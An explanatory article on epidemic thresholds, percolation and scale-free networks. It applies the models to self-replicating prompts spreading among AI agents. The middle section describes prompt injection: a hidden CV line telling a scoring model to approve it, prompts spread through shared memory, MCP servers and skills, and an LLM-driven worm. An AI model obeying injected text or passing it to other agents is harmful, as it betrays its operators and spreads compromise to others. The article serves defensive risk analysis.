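# Vanishing epidemic thresholds on heterogeneous networks and the spread of self-replicating prompts among AI agents

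## What is an epidemic threshold, and why ask about one for AI agents?

An epidemic threshold is the value of a contagion parameter below which an infection that starts from a few cases dies out, and above which it can persist in a share of a large population. The concept comes from the mathematical study of disease. Physicists and computer scientists have since applied it to computer viruses, rumours and other things that pass from host to host. The threshold depends on who has contact with whom. In several models of networks where a few members have vastly more contacts than the rest, it is at or near zero, so almost any infection could take hold. AI programs now read one another's messages and files, and researchers have made texts that copy themselves from one such program to the next, so whether their spread has a threshold has become a practical question.

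### Infection among equal mixers

Epidemic models assign each member of a population, or node, a state such as susceptible or infected. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a node can be infected again as soon as it recovers. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), a node that recovers is permanently immune. As the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) explains, an SIR epidemic always ends after reaching some fraction of the population, whereas an SIS epidemic can settle into an endemic state, in which the share of infected nodes stays roughly constant.

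Both models use two rates. The infection rate β is the rate at which an infected node transmits along one link to a susceptible contact. The recovery rate μ is the rate at which a case ends, so a case lasts 1/μ on average. Their ratio, λ = β/μ, is the expected number of transmissions along one link during one case if the contact stayed susceptible throughout.

Suppose now that every node has the same number of contacts, k, and keeps swapping them for new ones at random. Early in an outbreak nearly all of those contacts are susceptible, so an infected node causes new cases at the rate kβ for an average time of 1/μ. The reproduction number R, the mean number of new cases caused by a typical case early in an outbreak, is then

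R = kβ/μ = kλ.

One case leads on average to R cases, which lead to R², then R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the series 1 + R + R² + … adds up to 1/(1 − R), so the average total number of cases is finite however large the population. If R is above 1, each generation is larger on average than the last until susceptible nodes run short. The threshold is R = 1, or λ = 1/k.

If each node has four contacts and cases last a week on average, the threshold for λ is 1/4. With β = 0.2 per week, R is 0.8, and one imported case leads to an average of five cases, including itself, whatever the population size. A modest increase in β to 0.3 raises R to 1.2, and the infection can then reach a sizeable share of the population. For the SIS model, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* derives an endemic share of (λ − λc)/λ, where λc is the threshold, which gives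 one sixth of the population here. In the SIR model, the share z that ever catches the infection solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which gives about 31%.

Even in this simple case, R is an average, and chance matters while cases are few. If the length of a case varies as the standard model assumes, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out with probability 1/R, or five times in six at R = 1.2. The threshold is also perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain, even an SIS epidemic well above the threshold will eventually reach a point where nobody is infected, and it cannot then restart. In a large population, this can take so long that it hardly matters.

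### Uneven contacts

Real contact networks rarely look like the one in the example. A node's degree, k, is the number of contacts it has. The average degree is ⟨k⟩, and the average of the squared degree is ⟨k²⟩. Inequality between nodes raises ⟨k²⟩ because squaring gives the largest degrees disproportionate weight.

In many networks, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as a power law, k^(−γ), where γ is the degree exponent. These networks are called scale-free. If links are placed at random and the average degree is 4, fewer than one node in 10^25 has 40 contacts. Under a power law with γ = 2.5, which falls much more slowly, nodes with 40 contacts are only about 316 times rarer than nodes with 4. Nodes with far more contacts than average are called hubs, and a large scale-free network is sure to contain some.

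Pastor-Satorras and colleagues put the exponent of many real networks between 2 and 3. In that range, ⟨k⟩ approaches a finite value as the network grows, but ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit because larger networks have larger hubs, whose squared degrees raise the average. Real networks are finite, and physical or cognitive limits cap the degree of their hubs. In their review, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues therefore say more cautiously that ⟨k²⟩ is often overwhelmingly large.

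Why should ⟨k²⟩ matter to an infection? The reason is a sampling effect, and every later result about thresholds on networks uses it. Pick a node at random and it has ⟨k⟩ contacts on average. Pick a link at random instead, follow it to one of its ends, and you will tend to arrive at a node with more contacts than that. Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020), in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*, give the explanation in one step: a node of degree k sits at the end of k links, so the chance of arriving at it is proportional to k. Weighting each degree by k and averaging gives

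⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + (variance of k)/⟨k⟩.

The variance cannot be negative, so the result exceeds ⟨k⟩ unless all degrees are equal. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, credit the formula to the sociologist Scott Feld, who published it in 1991 in "Why your friends have more friends than you do".

The effect can be strong. Suppose a network has 100 nodes, of which 90 have 2 contacts each and 10 are hubs with 22 each. The average degree is 4, as before. The links have 400 ends in total, and 220 of them are at hubs. A randomly followed link therefore leads to a hub 55% of the time, although hubs make up a tenth of the nodes, and the node it leads to has 13 contacts on average.

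Lee and Jo warn that people often confuse following a random link to one of its ends with choosing a random node and then one of its contacts at random. The average degree of the node reached by following a link depends only on how degrees are distributed, but when a node is chosen first, the average also depends on how the network is wired. In a star, with one centre and 100 nodes attached to it, following a random link gives an average degree of 50.5, while choosing a node and then a contact gives 99. The two averages agree in large networks whose links join nodes without regard to degree, as the simplest epidemic calculations assume.

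An infection travels along links, so it reaches hubs early, and hubs can pass it on to many contacts. The infection with λ = 0.2 died out among equal mixers with four contacts each. In the network of 90 and 10, where nodes keep their degrees but constantly swap partners, a node infected through a link has 13 contacts on average and causes 2.6 new cases early in the outbreak. The average degree and the contagiousness per link are the same in both cases.

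Computer viruses are one case in which uneven contacts may have made such a difference. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani looked at records of virus infections from 1996 to 2000. Viruses that survived typically infected about one computer in a thousand or fewer, yet the main families had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Among equal mixers, an endemic share of one in a thousand requires R to be about 1.001, and it seems unlikely that every surviving virus happened to be that close to the threshold. They proposed that viruses spread over scale-free networks, on which their model has no threshold. The evidence was indirect, since the records counted infections but did not show which links the viruses had travelled along.

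### Prompts that copy themselves

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads inputs, decides what to do, and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a message, becomes part of the text the model uses to decide its next step. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal described this to US officials as a realistic route of attack. He did not expect the model to protect itself and recommended placing security controls outside it.

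In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose model scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by keeping commands and data strictly separate. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives text from its operator and from strangers as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token in the same way regardless of the source.

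For that reason David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, though developers can make it less likely to succeed and less harmful when it does. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, still describes defence against it as ongoing work. Defences that only make infection rarer can end an outbreak if the epidemic threshold is well above zero, but if the threshold is zero, they can slow or shrink an outbreak without being able to rule it out.

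A self-replicating prompt is an injected text that leads the agent reading it to pass it on to other agents, whereas most injected texts need only one victim. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a broader class, ideas and goals that induce the agents adopting them to spread them further, and distinguish several ways the copying can happen. Sometimes a shared memory stores incoming text word for word, so the system copies it without persuading any agent. Some strings compel a model to repeat them as soon as it reads them, but leave it useless for other work. In the researchers' experiments, the agents spread the idea through ordinary messages and files. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited.

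Epidemic terms apply fairly directly to AI agents. An agent is infected while it would still pass the self-replicating prompt on. The infection rate β is the rate at which an infected agent gets a given contact to read the prompt, act on it and become a source. The agent recovers when somebody clears the prompt from its working context and any stored notes it will read again. The SIS model is the natural choice if the cleaned agent would still be vulnerable to the same prompt, while SIR fits better if its operator has also permanently fixed the weakness.

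A self-replicating prompt differs from a traditional worm, which is program code that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a worm with a language model inside it. The worm works out a separate attack for each machine, takes control and installs a copy of itself. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 61.8% of them. A self-replicating prompt doesn't need to break in, because the agent that reads it already has permission to send mail or edit files.

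Hubs matter because agents meet in shared places. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention common codebases, group chats, marketplaces and social networks made for AI systems. Agents also use shared tool servers, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, and downloadable "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security analyzed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that the vendor flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. So did 26% of the flagged skills, and none of those ran code on installation. These percentages cover only components the vendor had already flagged, and they do not show that any of the texts copied themselves, but they suggest that attackers already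 use shared components to deliver instructions as well as code.

Some researchers have begun to apply the epidemic formulas to agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) includes a projection for 40,000 agents, each with five peers per interaction cycle, which again assumes equal mixing. But if agents are linked mainly through a few heavily used stores, servers and forums, the average number of peers may be a poor guide to how a prompt spreads. Could even a weakly contagious prompt then spread?

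The epidemic threshold depends on what the model assumes. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, examined power-law networks whose links stay fixed. In the SIS model, where recovered agents can be reinfected, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows whenever the largest degree keeps growing, even for γ above 3. In the SIR model, where recovered agents stay immune, it vanishes only if ⟨k²⟩ diverges. Whether agents stay immune after a clean-up can therefore determine whether the threshold vanishes. Network size also matters, as does the order of contacts, since an agent cannot pass on a text it has not yet read. Another factor is whether a hub can reach all its contacts at once. An agent that can answer only a few messages an hour infects far fewer others than its list of contacts would suggest, whereas a forum post can reach every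 agent that opens the page.

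## How does an epidemic become a percolation problem, and where does the mapping fail?

We can find the epidemic threshold for the SIR model on fixed links without following the outbreak through time. A recovered node is immune, so each link can carry the infection at most once. The final set of infected nodes depends on which links would transmit, not on when they do. The problem is then to find which nodes stay connected after removing the links that would not transmit.

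### Tossing the coins in advance

Before an outbreak begins, we can toss a weighted coin for each link in the contact network to decide whether it would transmit the infection if one of its ends were infected. We then delete the links that would not transmit and choose the first case. The infection will spread to every node connected to the first case by a chain of remaining links, and to no others.

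In bond percolation, physicists keep each link of a network with a fixed probability and ask whether a giant component remains, meaning a connected cluster whose share of the nodes does not shrink to zero as the network grows. For an epidemic, that probability is the transmissibility T, the chance that an infected node infects a given contact before it recovers. An outbreak can reach such a share of a large population only if there is a giant component, so the epidemic threshold is the value of T at which one first appears.

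Cox and Durrett (1988), in *Epidemics and forest fires*, prove in a few lines that the cluster and the outbreak are the same set of nodes. Any node that catches the infection got it from a neighbour, which got it from another neighbour, and so on back to the first case, so a chain of transmitting links connects the node to the first case. Conversely, if such a chain leads from the first case to a node, each node along it infects the next unless the next has already had the infection, so the infection reaches every node on the chain.

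Several people arrived at this idea separately. Cox and Durrett credit Mollison with noticing it in 1977 and Kuulasmaa with developing it in 1982, while Pastor-Satorras and colleagues trace it to work by Ludwig in 1975. Grassberger formulated it in 1983 for infections in which every link transmits at the same rate and every case lasts equally long. Newman applied it to random networks with any degree distribution in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), and this is the version that matters for networks with hubs.

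### From rates to transmissibility

T can be calculated from the infection rate β and the duration of a case. If a case lasts exactly τ, that time can be divided into τ/δt short steps of length δt. In each step the link fails to transmit with probability 1 − βδt, so the chance that it never transmits approaches e^(−βτ) as the steps shrink. The chance that it transmits at least once is therefore 1 − e^(−βτ). If every case lasts 1/μ, then T = 1 − e^(−λ), where λ = β/μ.

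In the standard SIR model, recovery happens at a constant rate μ, so the length of a case varies and follows an exponential distribution. Averaging over it gives

T = 1 − ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μτ) e^(−βτ) dτ = 1 − μ/(β + μ) = β/(β + μ).

T is the probability that transmission, at rate β, happens before recovery, at rate μ, which is β/(β + μ). For λ = 0.2, T is 1/6, or about 0.167. If every case lasted the same length of time, T would be about 0.181. Both values are below λ because λ also counts repeat transmissions along the same link, which have no effect once the contact has been infected.

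Newman pointed out that timing affects the final size of an outbreak only through the total probability of transmission, T. This holds when an infection lies dormant before it becomes contagious, or is most contagious halfway through a case. Two infections with the same T can therefore cause outbreaks of the same typical size even if one takes hours and the other takes months.

### The critical transmissibility

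When links join nodes at random apart from their degrees, short loops are rare, and a young outbreak branches like a family tree. Let p_k be the share of nodes with degree k. A node that catches the infection through a link has degree k with probability kp_k/⟨k⟩, the same weighting by degree as before. One of its k links leads back to the node that infected it, so it has k − 1 contacts left to infect and infects T(k − 1) of them on average. Averaging over k gives the reproduction number:

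R = T Σ (kp_k/⟨k⟩)(k − 1) = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

Setting R = 1 gives the critical transmissibility

T_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

If every node has degree 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 16 and T_c is 4/12, or 1/3. The earlier network, with nine ordinary nodes of degree 2 for every hub of degree 22, also has a ⟨k⟩ of 4, but its ⟨k²⟩ is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52, so T_c is 4/48, or 1/12. An infection can therefore cause an epidemic in that network with a quarter of the transmissibility it would need in the uniform one.

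These thresholds are higher than the ones for nodes that keep swapping partners. If the length of a case is exponentially distributed, T = 1/3 corresponds to λ = 1/2, twice the threshold for nodes that each have four contacts but keep swapping them. Fixed contacts raise the threshold because an infected node cannot use the link it caught the infection through, and further attempts on a contact it has already infected are wasted. In the network with hubs, fixing the links raises the threshold much less, from λ = 1/13 to λ = 1/11, because losing one contact makes little difference to a node with 22.

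Below the threshold, outbreaks stay small. The first case infects T⟨k⟩ others on average, and each of those starts a chain with an average total of 1/(1 − R) cases, so Newman's formula for the mean outbreak size is

1 + T⟨k⟩/(1 − R).

At T = 1/6, R is 0.5 on the network where every node has degree 4, and an outbreak averages about 2.3 cases. On the network with hubs, R is 2, and the infection can spread widely.

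A small change to this example makes the threshold vanish. If the ordinary nodes keep 2 contacts, the hubs have h contacts each, and there are just enough hubs to hold the mean at 4, then ⟨k²⟩ = 2h + 8 and the formula simplifies to T_c = 2/(h + 2). With 198 contacts per hub, hubs make up about 1% of the nodes and the threshold is 1/100. With 1,998 contacts per hub, they make up about 0.1% and the threshold is 1/1,000. As h grows without limit, ⟨k²⟩ diverges and T_c tends to zero, even though the mean number of contacts stays at 4.

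On a scale-free network with a degree exponent of 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ diverges as the network grows. Newman concluded that the threshold is then zero, and that precautions that only make transmission less likely could not eradicate the disease. He added that a cut-off on the number of contacts would make the threshold positive.

### How likely and how large

To find the size of an epidemic above the threshold, Newman used generating functions, which pack a whole degree distribution into one function. Define

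G₀(x) = Σ p_k x^k and G₁(x) = Σ kp_k x^(k−1)/⟨k⟩.

If each of a node's links independently fails to do something with probability x, G₀(x) is the chance that all the links of a randomly chosen node fail. G₁(x) is the corresponding chance for a node reached along a link, counting only its other links.

Now let u be the probability that a node reached along a link has no connection to the giant component through its other links. Each of these other links can fail to connect it in two ways: the coin toss deletes it, with probability 1 − T, or it survives but leads to a node that is itself unconnected, with probability Tu. Hence

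u = G₁(1 − T + Tu).

The value u = 1 always solves this equation and means that there is no giant component. A second solution, below 1, appears when TG₁′(1) exceeds 1. Since G₁′(1) is (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, this is the same threshold as before. The share of nodes in the giant component, and so the share that an epidemic infects, is

S = 1 − G₀(1 − T + Tu).

For the network of ordinary nodes and 22-contact hubs, G₁(x) = 0.45x + 0.55x²¹. At T = 1/6, solving the equations numerically gives u ≈ 0.50 and S ≈ 0.23. The epidemic reaches about 85% of the hubs but only 16% of the ordinary nodes.

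The equations also show that a vanishing threshold may imply little about the size of an outbreak. A node with 2 contacts escapes infection with probability at least (1 − T)², whatever happens in the rest of the network. In the version with 1,998-contact hubs, an infection with T = 0.01 is at ten times the threshold, yet it would reach fewer than 2% of the ordinary nodes.

Newman tested the theory on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes whose degrees followed a power law with a cut-off. He varied the transmission rates and how long infections lasted, and ran 10,000 outbreaks for each combination. The results for different combinations fell on the same curve when plotted against T. On one set of networks, the theory predicted a T_c of 0.329 and the simulations gave about 0.32. A model in which everyone mixes with everyone, and each case transmits to the same average number of others, predicted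 0.558.

### Correlated transmissions

Newman believed that the mapping was exact even when infections varied in length, and that an outbreak would behave as if every link transmitted with the average probability T. On that view, S is also the probability that an outbreak becomes an epidemic, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen first case belongs to the giant component.

Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, used a small example to show that it is wrong to treat transmissions along different links as independent, each with the average transmissibility T. Suppose every node has exactly two contacts. Half of all cases end immediately and infect nobody, and the other half last long enough that they are certain to infect both contacts. The average transmissibility is 1/2, and an outbreak stops at its first case half the time. If each link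 transmitted independently with T = 1/2, the outbreak would stop there only a quarter of the time.

All the links out of a node share that node's infectious period. A longer period makes transmission more likely along every one of them, so their outcomes are correlated. No choice of T can reproduce this correlation, because bond percolation treats each link as independent. Infectious periods would probably vary a great deal among AI agents, since one agent may lose its working context when a task ends while another keeps rereading an infected note for months.

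The simulations agreed well with the theory because Newman compared the average size of small outbreaks and the size of epidemics, and Kenah and Robins proved that varying infectious periods leave both unchanged. The size of an epidemic depends on the chance that it reaches each node, which can be found by tracing possible routes of infection backwards from that node. The node's contacts each have their own infectious period, so whether one would transmit to it is independent of whether another would. The same holds at every further step back. Traced this way, the process is ordinary bond percolation with probability T, so the mapping gives the right chance that an epidemic reaches any particular node.

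When infectious periods vary, the transmissions from the first case are correlated because they all depend on how long that case stays infectious. This lowers the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic. With exponentially distributed infectious periods, an epidemic on the network with 22-contact hubs still reaches 23% of nodes at T = 1/6, but an outbreak from a randomly chosen node becomes an epidemic only about 16% of the time. Kenah and Robins proved that whenever infectious periods vary and T is above the threshold, the probability of an epidemic is strictly less than the fraction of the network it infects.

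Kenah and Robins fix this by giving the links directions. They first draw a random infectious period for each node. Then, separately for each direction of each link, they add an arrow with a probability set by the infectious period of the node that would be transmitting. If a link gets arrows both ways, they replace them with an undirected link. They call the result an epidemic percolation network. In a population of any size, the nodes that catch the infection are exactly those that can be reached from the first case by following arrows and undirected links.

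In a large population, an epidemic is possible once the arrows create a giant strongly connected component, a set containing a sizeable fraction of all nodes, each of which can reach every other. This set and the nodes that can reach it form the giant in-component, and an epidemic follows if the first case is in it. The set and the nodes it can reach form the giant out-component, which the epidemic infects. Plain bond percolation has only one giant component, so it must treat the nodes that can start an epidemic and the nodes that become infected as the same.

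The threshold still holds for a related reason. Each pair of nodes in which the first can reach the second adds one to the number of nodes that the first can reach and one to the number that can reach the second. The average number of nodes that a node can reach therefore equals the average number that can reach it, so the two averages diverge at the same T.

Kenah and Robins tested their account in simulations where half the infections were short and half were long. Bond percolation consistently overestimated the probability of an epidemic, while epidemic percolation networks gave much closer estimates.

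Variation in infectiousness alone therefore does not change T_c. In *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*, Miller derived the same threshold, with T replaced by its average, for nodes that also vary in how easily they catch the infection, as long as infectiousness and susceptibility are independent. But when susceptibility varies, transmissions into a node are also correlated, and bond percolation then overestimates the size of an epidemic as well as its probability.

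The threshold itself moves if nodes that catch the infection easily also pass it on easily. Suppose the chance of transmission is the sender's infectiousness multiplied by the receiver's susceptibility, and both values are 0.2 for half the nodes and 0.6 for the other half. The average T is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But early cases are mostly nodes with the higher value, so R is 25% above what the formula gives for T = 0.16. A similar pattern seems plausible among agents, if a model that readily follows injected instructions also readily carries out the instruction to pass them on.

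In simulations on a random network of 10,000 nodes, Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026, *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*) found that a correlation between the transmission into a node and the transmissions out of it slightly raised the chance of infection. Earlier researchers had held that correlations could only reduce the probability and expected size of an epidemic. In all their simulations, the errors of bond percolation were negligible until the correlations passed a certain strength, so the simple mapping may often be good enough for a rough estimate.

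### Loops and correlated degrees

The branching argument assumes that an infected node's other contacts have not yet been infected. In many real networks, two contacts of the same node are also in contact with each other, so some transmissions reach a node that has already caught the infection by another route.

Each node in a square grid has four neighbours, as in the first example, where T_c was 1/3. Cox and Durrett report that T_c on the grid lies between 1/2 and about 0.593, a range that follows from Kuulasmaa's work. The lower end applies when all cases last equally long, and the upper end when each case infects either all its neighbours or none. So varying infectious periods can move the threshold on a network full of short loops, but not on a random network without such loops.

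The directed construction still describes an outbreak on the grid correctly, but the formula for T_c and the equations for u and S fail. *Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) accordingly warns that percolation does not work for calculation where short loops are common. Hiraoka and Saramäki found that triangles alone do not make the simple mapping less accurate, but they amplify the errors that correlated transmissions cause. *Dynamics of infectious disease in clustered networks with arbitrary degree distributions* (2010) also reports cases in which bond percolation poorly estimates an epidemic's final size when infectious periods vary.

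Miller argued that loops matter mainly at intermediate levels of transmissibility, because a weakly transmissible infection rarely travels all the way round a loop, and a highly transmissible one is almost sure to cause an epidemic if it infects any neighbour at all. A more detailed method works on the actual network but passes probabilities from node to node as if there were no loops. According to *Generating functions for message-passing on weighted networks* (2021), the threshold this method predicts is a rigorous lower bound on the real one.

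No such guarantee covers the formula for T_c, because it uses only the degrees and ignores which nodes link to which. Hubs may link mostly to other hubs or mostly to nodes with few contacts. *Extreme outbreaks in non-Markovian epidemics on complex networks* (2026) extends the percolation equations to such cases with P(k′|k), the probability that a link from a node of degree k leads to a node of degree k′. Let θ_k be the probability that a given neighbour of a degree-k node does not transmit to it. Then

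θ_k = Σ P(k′|k)[1 − T + Tθ_k′^(k′−1)],

where the sum runs over k′. The reasoning is the same as for u, except that there is now one equation for each degree. The threshold is the value of T at which these equations first have a solution with θ_k below 1. Near that point they become linear, and T_c is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries (k′ − 1)P(k′|k).

In the network of ordinary nodes and 22-contact hubs, T_c falls from 1/12 to 1/21, or about 0.048, if the hubs link only to one another, but an epidemic with T just above that value stays among the hubs. If instead every link from an ordinary node leads to a hub, about 18% of the hubs' links must still join two hubs, and T_c rises to about 0.155. The thresholds in these two cases differ by a factor of about three, even though every node has the same degree in both.

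### Outbreaks that need a clock

In all of these versions, one can still toss the coins before the outbreak begins. Kenah and Robins state that this requires the length of a case and the times of its transmissions not to depend on when the node caught the infection or on how the outbreak has gone so far. Links that appear or vanish during the outbreak violate this condition, and so do operators who start cleaning up faster once they hear of an attack. Newman also noted that his model needs the connections that exist at one moment, while surveys often count everyone a person has had contact with over a year.

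Reinfection is a more basic obstacle to the mapping. In the SIS model, a hub can infect a contact, recover, and catch the infection back from the same contact. The link between them has then transmitted once in each direction, and may transmit many more times. Percolation keeps or deletes each link only once, so it cannot represent these repeated transmissions.

Physicists still describe some epidemics with reinfection as a kind of percolation, but they have to include time as a dimension. *A Generalized Epidemic Process and Tricritical Dynamic Percolation* explains that epidemics with permanent removal produce the clusters of ordinary percolation, while those whose nodes become susceptible again lead to directed percolation. In directed percolation, each node appears once at every moment, and links point from earlier moments to later ones.

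## Why does the threshold vanish on scale-free networks?

The zero-threshold result came from an attempt to explain how computer viruses survived for months while infecting hardly any machines. If all machines had about the same number of contacts, this would require every such virus to have a spreading rate just above the threshold.

### Viruses that stayed rare and did not die

Kephart and White were among the first to apply epidemic models to computer viruses. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they did so in 1991 using a random network with directed links. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* classifies their model as homogeneous, meaning no machine has far more contacts than the rest.

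*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared models of this kind with incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Most known viruses had never caused a real incident, partly because many were below the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, and they infected surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses. The paper explained these last two findings separately. Growth could be slow because people exchange software mostly within local groups, and infections could be few because of a "kill signal", in which finding one infected machine prompts checks on its neighbours.

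In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani looked for a single explanation in the shape of the network. They measured what fraction of 814 viruses were still circulating a given time after they first appeared. The fraction fell sharply in the first two months and then decayed exponentially, so most viruses failed quickly. The lifetimes of 6 to 14 months given earlier describe the slower decay of the rest, with viruses that infected programs at the lower end.

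### The infected share at each degree

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani dropped the assumption that all nodes are alike and used what physicists call heterogeneous mean-field theory. This approximation treats all nodes of the same degree as alike and their contacts as constantly reshuffled. In the SIS model, let ρ_k be the share of degree-k nodes that are infected, and let Θ be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. Then

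dρ_k/dt = −μρ_k + βk(1 − ρ_k)Θ.

The first term is recovery, and the second is new infections. A share 1 − ρ_k of the degree-k nodes can catch the infection, and each of them has k links. Each link leads to an infected node with probability Θ, and links to infected nodes transmit at rate β.

As before, a link leads to a degree-k node with probability kp_k/⟨k⟩, so

Θ = Σ kp_kρ_k/⟨k⟩.

To find the threshold, suppose that infections are still rare, so that 1 − ρ_k is close to 1. Multiplying the equation for each degree by kp_k/⟨k⟩ and adding them all up gives

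dΘ/dt = (β⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − μ)Θ.

Θ grows if the bracket is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The threshold is therefore

λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The square appears because a node's degree affects both its chance of catching the infection and how fast it passes it on. A node with 100 contacts is 100 times as likely to catch a rare infection as a node with one contact, and once infected it passes the infection on 100 times as fast, so it contributes 10,000 times as much to the spread.

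If every node has k contacts, the formula gives a threshold of 1/k. For the earlier network with 22-contact hubs, it again gives 1/13. At λ = 0.1, an infection would die out if every node had four contacts, but it persists in the network with hubs. Solving the equations for a steady state shows about 5% of all nodes infected at any time, including about a quarter of the hubs but only 3% of the ordinary nodes.

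On a scale-free network, whether ⟨k²⟩ stays finite depends on how much the largest hubs add to it. Nodes with degrees between k and 2k contribute an amount proportional to k^(3−γ). If γ is 2.5, each doubling of the degree adds about 1.4 times as much as the doubling before it, so the total grows without limit. If γ is 3, every doubling adds the same amount, so the total still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. If γ is above 3, the contributions shrink with each doubling and the total converges. The threshold on an infinite network is therefore zero if γ is at most 3 and positive if γ is larger.

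### With immunity

An SIR epidemic has no steady state, but early on almost nobody has recovered, so it hardly matters whether recovery brings immunity. Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, carried the same approximation through to the end of an SIR outbreak. Let φ be the chance that a random link leads to a node that has had the infection by then. A node of degree k escapes with probability e^(−λkφ), so φ must satisfy

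φ = 1 − Σ kp_k e^(−λkφ)/⟨k⟩.

If all degrees are equal, this becomes z = 1 − e^(−Rz), the equation for a well-mixed population. A solution above zero appears once λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ exceeds 1, the same threshold as for SIS.

The percolation argument gave a slightly different threshold for SIR on fixed links, T_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). The two thresholds are easiest to compare as reciprocals. In the network with 22-contact hubs, 1/λ_c is 13 when contacts are reshuffled. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts 1 for the link through which a node caught the infection. If case lengths are exponentially distributed, repeat transmissions wasted on fixed links subtract another 1, giving the 11 found earlier.

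One of Moreno and colleagues' simulations shows the difference between the mean-field and percolation formulas. They ran SIR outbreaks on fixed random networks with an average degree of 6 and little variation around it, and measured a threshold of 0.184 ± 0.005. They considered this good agreement with their theory, although the mean-field formula gives 0.154. Every case in the simulation lasted exactly one time step, so λ was equal to the transmissibility, and the percolation formula gives 0.182.

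The correction matters when contacts are few and fairly even. When ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is in the thousands, subtracting 1 or 2 from it barely changes the threshold, and if the ratio grows without limit, all three versions of the threshold go to zero.

### A zero threshold with hardly any infections

The threshold determines whether an infection can persist, but not how many nodes it infects. For that we need the steady state of the SIS equation, in which

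ρ_k = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

For a node with few contacts, the share of time it spends infected is roughly proportional to its number of contacts. A node with 1/(λΘ) contacts is infected half the time. Beyond that point the share levels off, because more exposure has little effect on a hub that is already infected nearly all the time.

In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani solved these equations for power-law networks in which every node has at least m contacts. They treated the degree as continuous, which lets integrals replace the sums. The prevalence, ρ, is the share of nodes infected in the steady state.

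| Degree exponent | Threshold λ_c | Prevalence just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 < γ < 3 | 0 | proportional to λ^(1/(3−γ)) |
| γ = 3 | 0 | about 2e^(−1/(mλ)) |
| 3 < γ < 4 | (γ − 3)/(m(γ − 2)) | proportional to (λ − λ_c)^(1/(γ−3)) |
| γ > 4 | (γ − 3)/(m(γ − 2)) | proportional to λ − λ_c |

The change at γ = 4 comes from the levelling-off. How quickly prevalence rises depends on the next term in the expansion of ρ_k, which contains the average of k³. When γ is above 4, this average is finite and prevalence rises linearly from the threshold, as it does among equal mixers. When γ is between 3 and 4, the threshold is still positive but the average of k³ diverges. The largest hubs are then close to their limit as soon as the infection takes hold, and prevalence rises from zero very gradually. With γ = 3.5, doubling the distance above the threshold makes the infection about four times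 as common.

The case γ = 3 is worth working through, since it can be solved by hand. The degree distribution is p_k = 2m²/k³ and the average degree is 2m. Putting the steady-state ρ_k into the definition of Θ and dividing both sides by Θ leaves

1 = mλ ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ)).

However small λ is, a small enough Θ makes the logarithm large enough to balance the equation, so a steady state with some infection exists for every positive λ. But because logarithms grow slowly, Θ has to be extremely small when λ is small, and the prevalence is about 2e^(−1/(mλ)).

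When m = 3, the average degree is 6. If every node had six contacts and mixed equally, the threshold would be about 0.167. On the scale-free network, the formula gives a prevalence of about 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.02, about one node in 9 million is infected.

Hubs allow an infection this rare to persist. At λ = 0.05, a node needs about 2,350 contacts to be infected half the time, and only about one node in 600,000 has that many. These few nodes keep catching the infection from their many contacts and passing it back, while a node with three contacts is infected only about 0.13% of the time. At λ = 0.02, a node needs about 50 million contacts to be infected half the time. The zero threshold depends on hubs this large, which exist in an infinite network.

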